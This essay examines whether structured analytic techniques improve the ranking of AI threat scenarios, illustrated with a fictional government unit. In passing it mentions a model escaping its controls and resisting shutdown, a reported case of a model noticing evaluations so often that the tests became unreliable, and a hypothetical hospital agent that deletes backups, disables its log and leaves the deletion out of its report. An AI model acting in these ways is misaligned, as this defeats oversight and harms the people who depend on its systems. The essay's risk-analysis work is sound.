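# Do structured analytic techniques improve the ranking of AI threat scenarios?

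## What a ranking of threats is for, and how to tell whether it is good

Threat ranking puts possible harms in order so that an organisation that cannot work on all of them knows where to begin. Governments have long ranked floods, reactor accidents and terrorist plots. Governments and AI developers now also rank threats from artificial intelligence, where most of the top-ranked harms have not yet been seen. Some of them use a structured analytic technique (SAT), a written, step-by-step procedure meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. SAT designers expect these procedures to outperform an informed person working unaided. Experiments and mathematics can test part of that expectation.

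A government unit might have six analysts, enough money for serious work on two problems next year, and five scenarios on its list. In one, an extremist with little training uses a chatbot to make and release a pathogen. In another, criminals release AI agents that attack power and hospital networks. In a third, a developer's own model escapes its controls and copies itself to outside computers. In a fourth, a fault in one widely used model stops payments, clinics and ports on the same day. In the fifth, institutions gradually hand decisions to AI systems until people can no longer take them back.

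Each of these is a threat scenario: a description of a chain of events that leads from a cause, such as the misuse or failure of an AI system, to a harm. An analyst can ask how likely each link in a particular chain is, but can't put a probability on a topic such as "bioterrorism". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives a practical reason to write scenarios down before measuring anything: analysts have limited resources and should use them on the scenarios likely to add most to the total risk. The team therefore needs a rough ranking before it can decide which scenarios to rank carefully. Quick, low-effort methods usually produce that first ranking, and a scenario that they wrongly put at the bottom may never be looked at again.

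The usual measure is expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose the unit estimates that the pathogen release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening next year and would kill two million people, while the network attack has a 1 in 20 chance and would kill 4,000. Expected harm is then 2,000 deaths for the pathogen release (0.001 × 2,000,000) and 200 for the network attack (0.05 × 4,000). The pathogen release has ten times the expected harm although it is fifty times less likely. Not everyone accepts that a small chance of two million deaths is equivalent to 2,000 certain ones, and expected harm doesn't measure how much of either risk the unit's money could remove.

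These figures are invented. A real unit would have only some test results, a few incidents and a good deal of opinion, so it would probably use categories instead. Categories form an ordinal scale, whose numbers give only an order, so 4 is more than 2 but not necessarily twice as much. The chip maker NVIDIA scores its models this way, from MR1 to MR5, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Engineers document the results for a model at MR1, while a model at MR5 needs the approval of an independent committee. An order is enough to decide who signs off, but not to decide whether one scenario rated 4 deserves more money than three rated 2.

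When people give probabilities, calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events that a calibrated forecaster calls 10 per cent likely will occur. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without ranking anything, for example by giving every scenario on a list a probability of 10 per cent when one in ten of them will come true. Coherence is whether a set of probabilities follows the rules of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive and exhaustive options sum to 1.

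### From the CIA to AI safety

Structured analytic techniques (SATs) come from intelligence work. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) traces them to Richards Heuer, who joined the CIA in 1951. His book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) applied psychologists' findings on biased judgement to intelligence analysis. The best-known SAT is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which uses a table to compare each item of evidence with each possible explanation. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2017), Artner, Girven and Bruce group SATs by purpose. Diagnostic techniques expose assumptions and arguments, contrarian ones challenge the prevailing view, and imaginative ones generate new scenarios.

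Structured analytic techniques went from a specialist's toolkit to official practice after two intelligence failures, the attacks of September 2001 and the agencies' wrong judgements about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. Reformers wanted analysts to take alternatives seriously. The *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, which became law on 17 December of that year, has one section on alternative analysis and another on analytic integrity. Under the analytic-integrity provision, *50 USC 4031a*, reviewers check, among other things, whether intelligence products "incorporate, where appropriate, alternative analyses". That wording prescribes no particular technique, and the agencies chose their own. The Defense Intelligence Agency began training every new analyst in four techniques, and Marine Corps Intelligence worked with the research organisation RAND on a set of 28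 structured models and techniques for the battlefield.

When Artner and colleagues interviewed managers and analysts in 2014, they found no agency that routinely measured how often its people used SATs or what difference the techniques made. Agencies graded samples of their finished papers for quality, but the graders did not check whether the papers had been right.

AI safety has adopted these techniques, but the gap in the evidence remains. The *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, calls prospective risk analysis and structured techniques "often necessary" for risks that have not yet occurred. The techniques it lists include scenario analysis, probabilistic risk assessment, causal diagrams and the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates over several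 rounds. The statement starts from the dilemma that early action against a risk may turn out to be wasted, while waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared. It also notes that AI risk assessors do not yet use the techniques widely, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) repeats that observation more than a year later.

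The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, makes the techniques look more established. Its tables of methods include scenario planning, forecasting, Delphi panels, probabilistic risk assessment and risk matrices, and give examples of most of them being used in AI. It also notes that some developers put basic matrices in their safety frameworks. In June, an expert panel of 272 people used the Delphi method to rank AI risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These accounts are compatible, since a method can have several published examples and still be rare in daily practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management practices "remains limited", and that choosing among the diverse risks is still a key challenge for policymakers.

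Both editions of the Singapore Consensus cite nuclear safety and aircraft control as fields where structured techniques are routine. The precedent is weaker than it sounds, because reactor engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail, and nobody has such records for a model escaping its controls. In that respect the six analysts are closer to Heuer's colleagues, who worked from fragmentary evidence, often about an adversary who adapts.

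### Four tests of a ranking method

The obvious way to test a technique's accuracy is to try it on cases where the right order is already known. An experimenter lets one group use the technique and another work however it likes, then counts how often each group puts the larger risk first. The second group is needed because a technique that gets 70 per cent of pairs right is a hindrance if people get 75 per cent right without it. Early experiments on SATs were few and their results uneven. Artner and colleagues cite work from the Joint Military Intelligence College in 2000, in which structured hypothesis testing markedly improved analysts' accuracy in one controlled experiment and had little effect in another.

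Estimates can be checked for coherence without knowing what will happen. Suppose the unit's experts put the chance of any AI catastrophe by 2035 at 5 per cent, and then give 4 per cent to misuse, 3 to loss of control and 2 to accidents. If those three routes cover everything and do not overlap, the total should be 9 per cent, so at least one number is wrong. This matters for a ranking because a threat could be given more weight merely because the list splits it into several parts. Verbal estimates hide such faults. The National Research Council imagines two mutually exclusive events, one "unlikely" and the other an "even chance", and asks how much probability is left for everything else, which nobody can say. Passing the test proves little, though, since made-up probabilities can also sum to 1.

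A separate question is whether a method gives similar rankings when different people use it, or when the same person uses it again. If two teams apply one method to the same five scenarios and choose different top twos, the ranking depends more on the teams than on the threats. Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, came across this problem after a 1951 estimate called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he asked his colleagues what odds they attached to the phrase, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

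Some disagreement over rankings comes from experts' different beliefs about the world. Tegmark and colleagues quote the first International AI Safety Report, which said that some experts considered loss of control within the next several years implausible and others considered it likely. If a procedure led those experts to agree without giving them any new evidence or argument, that would be a reason to distrust it. A method can also produce agreement by giving every scenario the same score.

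The unit is paying for analysis that is useful to the decision maker. The National Research Council measures usefulness with a concept from decision analysis, the value of information, which is how much better people decide with a piece of information than without it. By that measure, a method that rates all five scenarios "high" is worth nothing to a team that can fund two, even if every rating is correct. Asking officials whether they liked the analysis is a poor substitute for this measure because, as Artner and colleagues point out, some readers may care at least as much about support for their side in a political dispute as about analytic quality.

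### Heuer's case against accuracy

In a talk to a National Research Council committee on 8 December 2009, Heuer argued that accuracy was a problematic measure of techniques such as ACH. A judgement rests on what analysts know at the time, and circumstances then change. It is also a matter of probability, so one outcome cannot settle whether it was sound. An invasion does not prove an analyst wrong for having given it a 30 per cent chance. He thought the quality of the analysis was a better test. The following year, when colleagues proposed experiments on ACH, he replied that common sense was enough to show the benefit of starting from several hypotheses, and that he would be inclined to ignore a test that did not copy working conditions exactly.

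This has some merit. In RAND's pilot review of finished intelligence papers, Artner and colleagues found that the minority using SATs covered a broader range of possible outcomes than the rest. That breadth is useful when the danger is a scenario nobody thought of. Gustafson similarly argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that even if the techniques improve accuracy only modestly, they leave a record that others can review and revise, and the discipline lowers the risk of catastrophic misjudgement. Such a record would help the six analysts, because whoever inherits their ranking could find and change the assumption that put the pathogen on top.

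But Heuer's objection applies only to scoring judgements one at a time. Over several hundred judgements, an experimenter can check whether events judged 30 per cent likely happened about 30 per cent of the time. Gustafson's point about catastrophic misjudgement is a claim about accuracy, so it needs the kind of test that Heuer hoped to do without.

A more serious problem with "quality" is that a process can look rigorous and still mislead. If quality means listing alternatives and documenting assumptions, a paper that follows the technique will score well almost by definition. The technique also doesn't remove intuition. An analyst who must mark a piece of evidence as "consistent" or "inconsistent" with a hypothesis is still making a gut judgement, and putting many such judgements in a table makes them look like a result. Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which devil's advocacy,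 where someone is assigned to attack the favoured view, sometimes left people more confident in the hypothesis they already preferred. An observer who graded only the process would have missed this effect.

The National Research Council held that every method should be evaluated both for its plausibility, given basic science, and for its performance in conditions as close as possible to the analysts' own. This is the sounder position, because a technique whose process looks good is worth trying but should not decide where money goes until it has been shown to perform well.

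### When the outcome never arrives

Performance is hard to observe when the events are catastrophes. Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of some disaster at 1 in 1,000, another puts it at 1 in 10,000, and twenty years pass without it. The probability of this was 0.999²⁰, or about 98.0 per cent, under the first estimate and 0.9999²⁰, or about 99.8 per cent, under the second. The outcome is only 1.02 times as likely under the second estimate, though the two estimates differ tenfold. It would take more than 2,500 years without the disaster to favour the lower estimate by ten to one, and that assumes the yearly chance stays fixed, which nobody expects of AI.

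Successful prevention makes the record even harder to interpret. If the unit ranks the pathogen first, pays for better screening of DNA orders and sees no attack, the ranking may have been right or pointless. Casper and Mindermann describe assessing loss of control as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

So researchers test the methods on laboratory problems with a computable answer. Participants learn how common each of several explanations is and how often each one produces a given clue. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, then gives the correct answer, and the experimenter can measure how far off each participant was. Analysts of real AI scenarios aren't given those rates, so the experiments show whether a technique helps people combine evidence, but not whether it helps them find or interpret it. Still, a technique that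 confuses people who have all the numbers is unlikely to help analysts who must work without them.

Short-range forecasts come closer to real work, because the questions concern actual events and resolve within months. Given enough of them, we can measure a forecaster's calibration. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue that closer alignment between forecasting and SATs would improve analysts' judgements about the future. The main weakness of short-range forecasts as a test is that someone who can tell a 30 per cent event from a 50 per cent one may be unable to tell a 1 in 1,000 event from a 1 in 10,000 one.

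Precursor events offer a partial check on the scenarios. To escape its developer, a model would have to copy itself and resist shutdown, and Casper and Mindermann describe experiments that measure such abilities one at a time. They also report that posts about emotional dependence rose sharply on a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users nearly six months before the mainstream press noticed. A precursor shows that one step in a scenario is possible, which is far from showing that the whole scenario will happen. The absence of a precursor has also become harder to interpret. The testing organisation Apollo Research found that Claude 4.6 remarked on being under evaluation so often that the tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

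A scoring rule can be checked mathematically, without recruiting participants or waiting for outcomes. An analyst invents pairs of risks, sets the probability and harm of each, and checks whether the rule ranks them by expected harm. The results apply fully to AI because the arithmetic is the same whatever the risks are. This check can show that a rule is faulty before anyone uses it, but it cannot show that the rule will produce a correct ranking, since even a flawless rule will rank the five scenarios wrongly if the six analysts give it bad estimates.

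## Listing the scenarios and challenging the list

The six analysts in the imaginary government unit have five scenarios, and whatever matrix, panel or model they use next will rank only those five. They need some idea of what is missing before they start ranking, and experiments suggest that they will find this hard.

### The missing branches

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which students judged why a car might fail to start. Each student looked at a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes, and estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each branch. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three branches removed. Anyone who noticed the gap should have moved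 the missing branches' share of failures into "all other problems". The students moved very little of it, and professional mechanics who did the same task also moved far too little.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if nobody forgot the missing causes | "Other" as estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
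| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Students assigned the rest of the missing probability to the causes that were still listed. Those who saw the full tree blamed the battery for 26.4 per cent of failures, compared with 43.2 per cent among those who saw the first shortened tree. In a second study, people who saw shortened trees also thought that a failure to start, from any cause, was less likely. Leaving threats off a list can therefore make the listed ones look relatively bigger and the total danger look smaller.

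Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years in the trade, almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That is a little harsh, because the mechanics moved 41 per cent of the missing branches' probability to "other", compared with 16 per cent for the students who saw the same shortened tree. Experience seems to have helped, though there were only 16 mechanics and they still missed more than half of that probability. The six analysts have no comparable experience, since none of them has seen an AI catastrophe, so it would be surprising if they did better than the mechanics.

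Analysts can run this experiment on themselves to find out whether they treat their list of scenarios as complete. One analyst hides two of the five scenarios, adds a line for "anything else", and asks a colleague from outside the unit to divide the total risk among the lines. If "anything else" gets about the same share as it does when all five are visible, the colleague is treating the shortened list as complete, and the unit is probably treating its own list the same way.

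Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the effect. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability). They may think of them but be unsure where they belong, and so put a faulty ignition under "battery" (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). Each problem needs a different remedy: prompts for forgetting, clearer definitions for ambiguity, and a reviewer who had no part in making the list for misplaced trust.

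### Drawing up the list

Most teams start with brainstorming. A facilitator asks one question, such as how an AI system could contribute to a thousand deaths in the next five years. Participants offer ideas without criticizing each other's, the facilitator groups the ideas, and the team chooses which to develop into scenarios. When researchers compare five people brainstorming together with five people working separately, the people working separately usually produce more ideas, even after duplicates are removed from their lists.

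Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe showed in 1987 that much of the loss comes from waiting to speak. They put people in separate rooms and used lights to make them take turns, as they would in a meeting. Output fell to about half, or less, of what people produced when they could speak freely. Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, reviewed research on 12 SATs and similarly concluded that working face to face lowers creativity. His own experiment supported this, although it involved only 21 graduate students.

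The analysts should therefore write their first lists alone. They can then share them, because other people's ideas can prompt new ones if nobody has to wait for a turn. Paul Paulus and Huei-Chuan Yang found in 2000 that groups who passed written ideas around produced more ideas than the same number of people working separately. These experiments mostly used everyday topics and counted ideas, and a long list of AI scenarios may still contain many versions of the same cyberattack.

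Brainstorming also relies on memory, and people remember what they have read about. When Slovic and colleagues compared two American newspapers with death statistics, they found more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases, although diseases killed about 16 times as many people. The public's estimates of how often each cause killed people followed the coverage, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.85 after the researchers allowed for the true frequencies. They added that public concern may also drive coverage. A list of AI threats drawn from memory is likely to favour harms that make a dramatic story. The unit's fifth scenario, the slow transfer of decisions to machines, is easy to leave out because it doesn't happen on any particular day.

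Prompts help here, and past engineering failures supply good ones. Slovic and colleagues list ways in which experts have overlooked a path to disaster, and several carry over to AI with little change:

- **Several safeguards fail from one cause.** At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. Two AI monitors built on the same model could share a weakness in the same way.
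- **A safety measure changes behaviour.** Levees encouraged people to build on flood plains, and average yearly losses rose although floods became rarer. A company that trusts its monitoring may give an AI agent access that it would otherwise refuse.
- **Harm builds up slowly.** People recognised mining accidents as a cost of coal long before they discovered what acid rain did to ecosystems.
- **Operators misread the system.** Staff at Three Mile Island repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor and took the wrong action.

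A team can also find gaps by crossing factors. It picks two or more things that could vary, puts them in a grid, and tries to write a scenario for every cell. Suppose the unit asks whether anyone intended the harm, and whether it involves one AI system or many. Its first four scenarios fill one cell each. The extremist with a chatbot is intended harm with one system, the criminals' agents are intended harm with many, the escaped model is unintended harm with one, and the fault that stops payments and clinics is unintended harm with many copies. The gradual loss of human decision-making falls in the same cell as that fault, which suggests a third factor, whether the harm is sudden or slow. Adding it doubles the grid to eight cells, and the two for intended, slow harm are empty. The unit could fill one with a scenario nobody there had thought of, in which a small group uses AI systems over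 several years to take control of a state.

The grid can reveal gaps only along the factors that the team chose. Artner and colleagues found a CIA paper whose authors called two factors decisive without explaining why they had picked them. Most of the scenario papers in one of their samples did not explain how the scenarios were developed, so readers could not tell whether they came from a systematic search or a hunch.

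Analysts can use a key assumptions check to find beliefs that kept scenarios off the list. Artner and colleagues describe a CIA paper in which analysts applied the check to a widely shared judgement. The analysts first wrote down the four assumptions it rested on. For each one, they set out the evidence for and against, noted what they didn't know, and worked out what would follow if the assumption was wrong. They also asked whether it had once been true but no longer was. In an appendix, they recorded their confidence in each assumption, any dissent, and how far the conclusion depended on it.

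Asking which assumptions have expired is especially useful with AI. An analyst who left out biological attacks two years ago because "the attacker would still need a trained virologist" may have been right then. Artner and colleagues found little or no evidence on whether particular SATs, including the assumptions check, correct the errors they target. Still, the check takes an afternoon and leaves a record, so the case for using it does not need to be very strong.

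### Attacking the list

Once a team has a list, it tends to defend it. A premortem tries to prevent this by having the team explain an imagined failure. The leader announces that it is 2031, the plan has failed and many people have died from something the unit did not rank. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down how it happened. The leader then collects one reason at a time from each person until there are no more, and the team revises its list. A paper from the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the American agencies, used a similar exercise called "what if". The paper supposed that a bad event had occurred and worked out what could have triggered it, when, by whom and by what method, but deliberately gave no likelihood.

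The premortem's popularity rests partly on a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, in which people explained events they were told to treat as certain or as possible. People gave more reasons when the event was presented as certain, and it mattered little whether it was in the past or the future. The experimenters counted the reasons but did not check whether they were correct, although consultants often cite the result as proof that premortems make people better at identifying the correct reasons for failure.

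In a more direct test in 2010, Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 people assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who listed pros and cons or wrote an ordinary critique. The experiment doesn't show whether this made their judgments more or less accurate, because that depends on whether the plan was worse than they had thought.

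In devil's advocacy, the team states its view and reasons, the advocate makes the best case against them, and the team responds and then keeps, changes or drops the view. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments found that people made better decisions when they received a devil's advocate's critique along with an expert's advice than when they received the advice alone. This is reasonable support for criticism, although it doesn't show that the critic should be playing a role.

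In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups containing a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone played the role. The sincere dissenters stimulated more and better solutions, perhaps because people easily discount an objection when they know the speaker may not believe it. This fits the studies in which devil's advocacy left people more attached to their first view. If an analyst in the unit thinks loss of control is overrated, she should make the case herself, rather than have the leader assign it to a colleague who disagrees with her.

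Even when a paper presents two opposing views, readers may not know whether the analysts hold them. Artner and colleagues reviewed a paper built on a Team A/Team B exercise, in which two groups each argue fully for a rival hypothesis. They liked that it avoided the bland compromise of some jointly agreed papers, but it did not disclose whether the analysts actually disagreed or had only taken sides for the exercise.

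A red-team review goes further by bringing in people from outside the team. (AI developers also use "red-teaming" more narrowly, to mean attempts to make a model misbehave.) The reviewers receive the list, its definitions and its assumptions, but not the draft ranking. They work separately, often from the point of view of an attacker who has read the list and wants to do something that isn't on it. They submit additions and objections in writing, and the team must accept or answer each one. Of the explanations for the fault-tree effect, misplaced trust is the one this review addresses best. The method has less experimental support than devil's advocacy, and a red team whose members attend the same conferences and read the same papers as the unit may share its blind spots.

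### Reviews of the techniques

The evidence is stronger for some of these methods than for others, but reviewers disagree about how much stronger. In *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Coulthart reviewed a random sample of more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong evidence for three of the 12 techniques: brainstorming, devil's advocacy and ACH. He also found that conflict tends to improve analysis, which agrees with the experiments on dissent. Given his finding about face-to-face work, the evidence for brainstorming applies to a version that many offices don't use.

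Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is the contested technique. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) reject Coulthart's favourable verdict, which he repeated in a 2017 article. They point to small samples, missing control groups and studies that never measured accuracy. Later experiments have strengthened their case, while brainstorming and devil's advocacy have held up better. Those two techniques help to generate or challenge possibilities, whereas ACH is supposed to weigh evidence, so success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other.

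Coulthart also surveyed 80 analysts at one American agency and found that one in three never used SATs. Training was the factor most closely associated with use, and he found no significant link between use and time pressure. That is surprising, because almost everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed said that many analysts considered the techniques too time-consuming. Perhaps analysts cite a lack of time when they haven't been taught the techniques or don't rate them highly.

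In a RAND pilot study, Artner and colleagues examined finished papers instead. They found signs of SATs in 18 of 63 papers: 6 of 29 CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014, 4 of 14 National Intelligence Council products, and 8 of 20 papers from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Alternative scenarios were the most common technique. Papers without SATs usually assumed that current trends would continue, which explains why the papers with SATs covered a wider range of outcomes.

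This is encouraging for list-making but weak evidence that the techniques caused the difference. Authors chose when to use them, and an author who already expects surprises is more likely to use scenarios. The reviewers also knew which papers used the techniques when they judged them, and they didn't check which outcomes came true. Artner and colleagues describe the findings as preliminary, and the agencies never paid for a larger study.

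Many practitioners, like Heuer, doubt that any procedure can replace expertise. They defend SATs because the exercise sometimes produces an insight that nobody had at the start, rather than because it makes judgments more accurate. Artner and colleagues compare this view of intelligence to football scouting, where the scout helps the coach prepare for an opponent and does not predict who will win.

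This is a good argument when the task is listing threats. The empty cells in the unit's grid led to a useful scenario, whether or not it ever happens. But insight can also be tested. Two teams could each spend three hours listing threats, one with a technique and one without, and outside experts who didn't know which team used it could count the new scenarios worth keeping. Practitioners' experience shows that people have good ideas during these exercises, but until somebody runs this test for AI threats, we can't tell from that experience whether they would have had fewer without them.

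Welton Chang and colleagues argue in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018) that biases often come in opposite pairs, such as overconfidence and underconfidence, but most SATs push in only one direction. If analysts are already too cautious, a technique that makes them doubt themselves will make their judgements worse. Analysts may be too cautious, since Mandel and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident. Chang and colleagues also object that a technique with many steps requires many small judgements, and two analysts can differ on every one.

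A team listing threats can exaggerate a danger as well as miss one. Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more probable, whatever the evidence. They recall the biologists who drew attention to remote risks from recombinant DNA and soon regretted it, because the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity. A team that has been imagining how an AI model could escape should likewise expect to find escape more plausible afterwards. The team can guard against this by writing down a rough probability for each scenario before the exercise and asking what new fact or argument justifies each later increase.

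### One line or four

How finely a team divides its list also affects the ranking. People tend to give the parts of an event a higher total probability than the whole event, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. Mandel and colleagues report two experiments, published by David Mandel in 2005, in which students forecast terrorism either as a single event or in two parts, attacks by Al Qaeda and attacks by people unconnected with it. The two parts cover every case, yet their probabilities added up, on average, to 2.4 times the estimate for the single event. At that ratio, someone who gave terrorism a 20 per cent chance would give its two parts a total of 48 per cent.

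Professional experience doesn't remove the effect, since Mandel and colleagues found it in British intelligence analysts. Avoiding numbers doesn't remove it either. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, a survey on medical judgement, respondents assessed possible diagnoses for the same cases using words, numbers or both. Their totals exceeded 100 per cent on every type of scale, and rose further when the survey split "other" into named diseases.

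*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a mathematical model of human judgement, offers one explanation. In this model, a person estimates the probability of an event by imagining N cases and counting those in which it happens. With few cases the count is unreliable, so the person pulls the answer towards one half. If the true probability is p and α measures the strength of the pull, the average estimate is (Np + α) / (N + 2α).

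If N = 18, α = 1 and AI misuse has an 8 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the average estimate for misuse as a whole is (1.44 + 1) / 20, or 12.2 per cent. If analysts divide misuse into four mutually exclusive types with a 2 per cent chance each, the average estimate for each type is (0.36 + 1) / 20, or 6.8 per cent, and the four add up to 27.2 per cent. Every estimate includes an extra α / (N + 2α), here 5 percentage points, so the total for the four types includes it four times. For M parts, the total exceeds the estimate for the whole by (M − 1)α / (N + 2α). The pull towards one half is a sensible correction for someone making a single estimate from little information, but it distorts the results when people add estimates up or compare totals.

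This may be why detailed scenarios can make forecasts worse. Artner and colleagues mention two experiments from a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson replied that agencies use scenarios to prepare for several futures rather than to predict one. That is fair unless the same people then estimate how likely each future is, as a team ranking AI threats does.

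Splitting a line also changes its rank even when everyone's numbers are coherent. For example, the unit might put the expected harm of misuse at 1,200 deaths a year, loss of control at 700 and a widespread system failure at 400. It then replaces "misuse" with four lines: pathogens (500), cyberattacks (300), chemical weapons (250) and armed drones (150). The last column below shows the result if splitting also inflates each part by Mandel's factor of 2.4. That factor comes from students judging terrorism, so it is only an illustration.

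| Rank | Misuse as one line | Misuse as four lines, total unchanged | Misuse as four lines, total inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misuse: 1,200 | Loss of control: 700 | Pathogens: 1,200 |
| 2 | Loss of control: 700 | Pathogens: 500 | Cyberattacks: 720 |
| 3 | System failure: 400 | System failure: 400 | Loss of control: 700 |
| 4 | | Cyberattacks: 300 | Chemical weapons: 600 |
| 5 | | Chemical weapons: 250 | System failure: 400 |
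| 6 | | Armed drones: 150 | Armed drones: 360 |

The unit can fund work on two lines of the list. Splitting misuse moves loss of control into first place if the numbers are coherent, but pushes it out of the top two if they are inflated, so that both grants go to misuse. The ranking changes even though the threats haven't, so someone who wanted a particular result could get it by editing the list. An expert panel that works from a fixed taxonomy, such as the 24 categories used in 2026, has accepted someone's decision about how to divide the threats before it gives its first estimate.

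A workable rule is to split a line on the list only if its parts need different countermeasures, and to apply this test to every line. Screening DNA orders does not stop cyberattacks, so pathogens and cyberattacks should have separate lines. "Loss of control" should probably become at least two lines, because securing a developer's computers against a model that tries to escape requires different measures from detecting one that sabotages research from inside. Each line should also specify who or what starts the chain of events, what the AI system contributes, the smallest harm that counts and the period covered.

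The unit's original list fails this test. Its pathogen scenario requires an extremist with a chatbot and little training, while the fifth scenario covers any institution that hands any important decision to AI. An exact comparison would favour the broad scenario only because it can come true in more ways. The analysts could widen the pathogen scenario to anyone who uses AI to cause an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people, and narrow the fifth to particular decisions, such as those of courts or armed forces.

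They should then estimate each group as a whole before estimating its parts, and compare the totals. If the parts add up to more than the whole, they should first check whether seeing the parts listed reminded them of causes they had forgotten when they judged the whole, as the fault-tree experiment suggests can happen. If it did, they should raise the estimate for the whole. Only then should they scale the parts down to match, to remove any excess that comes from unpacking. Finally, they should rank the list both split and merged. If the two rankings lead to funding different threats, the team should settle how to divide the list before it argues about the scores.

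## Weighing evidence with the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Once the unit has settled its list, it has to work out what new evidence means. Suppose an AI agent that looks after a hospital's computers deletes the backup files. The agent may have misread a vague instruction (an accident), been told by somebody to do harm (misuse), or pursued a goal its operators had not given it (misalignment). The explanation affects the ranking, since an accident is a reason to worry more about system failures, and misalignment about loss of control.

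Analysts can use the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to choose between explanations like these. Researchers have tested it on working analysts, which is unusual for a structured analytic technique, and the results are mostly poor.

### The eight steps

Heuer thought that most analysts pick the answer they already suspect, check that the evidence fits it, and stop, although the same evidence may fit other answers just as well. He designed ACH to break this habit. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps, which the unit could apply to the hospital as follows.

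1. The analysts list every explanation worth considering. Heuer recommends a group with mixed backgrounds and warns that more than seven explanations may be unmanageable. An explanation that is merely unproven stays on the list, because nobody looks for evidence about one that has gone.
2. They list the evidence, including their own assumptions and anything they would expect to see but don't.
3. They draw a table with explanations across the top and evidence down the side. Taking one item of evidence at a time, they mark whether it is consistent with each explanation.
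4. They reword the explanations if necessary and delete evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but says little about which illness it is.
5. They work down each column and rank the explanations by the evidence against them. The one with the least against it is provisionally the most likely.
6. They ask which few items decided the result, and what would follow if those items were wrong or somebody had faked them.
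7. They report how likely each explanation is, including the ones they rejected.
8. They write down which future events would change their minds.

Step 5 is the controversial one. In the scored version that analysts now learn, they rate each cell of the table from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), but add up only the negative ratings. Mandel and colleagues give an example with two hypotheses and five items of evidence. Hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, so it scores −2. Hypothesis B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, so it scores −1. ACH ranks B higher, although four items strongly favour A and only one weakly favours B.

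Heuer reasoned that anyone can compile a long list of evidence consistent with a reasonable hypothesis, but clear evidence against one is hard to find. He took the idea from science, where researchers try to reject hypotheses and tentatively keep those they can't reject. Mandel and colleagues suspect this is a misapplication of the philosopher Karl Popper's argument about universal claims, such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. The hypothesis that the hospital's agent misread an instruction concerns one event, and hardly any single fact would rule it out.

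The scores also depend on where each analyst draws the line between −1 and −2, so analysts who agree about the evidence can still rank the hypotheses differently. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items count weakly against A and that three items count more strongly against B. All three give A a score of −5. One uses −2 freely and gives B −6, and therefore prefers A. Another uses −2 sparingly and gives B −3, and therefore prefers B. The third gives B −5, which makes a tie.

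### The hospital incident under Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines the base rate of each explanation (how often it is right in incidents of this sort) with the likelihood of each item of evidence (how often it would appear if that explanation were true). The figures below are invented. The ACH ratings in brackets are −1 for a likelihood under 0.5 and 0 otherwise, since positive ratings wouldn't count.

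| | Accident | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent was clearing storage space when it deleted the files | 0.9 (0) | 0.5 (0) | 0.5 (0) |
| It switched off its activity log first | 0.2 (−1) | 0.6 (0) | 0.6 (0) |
| No saved instruction asks it to do harm | 0.9 (0) | 0.3 (−1) | 0.9 (0) |
| Its final report left out the deletion | 0.4 (−1) | 0.6 (0) | 0.8 (0) |
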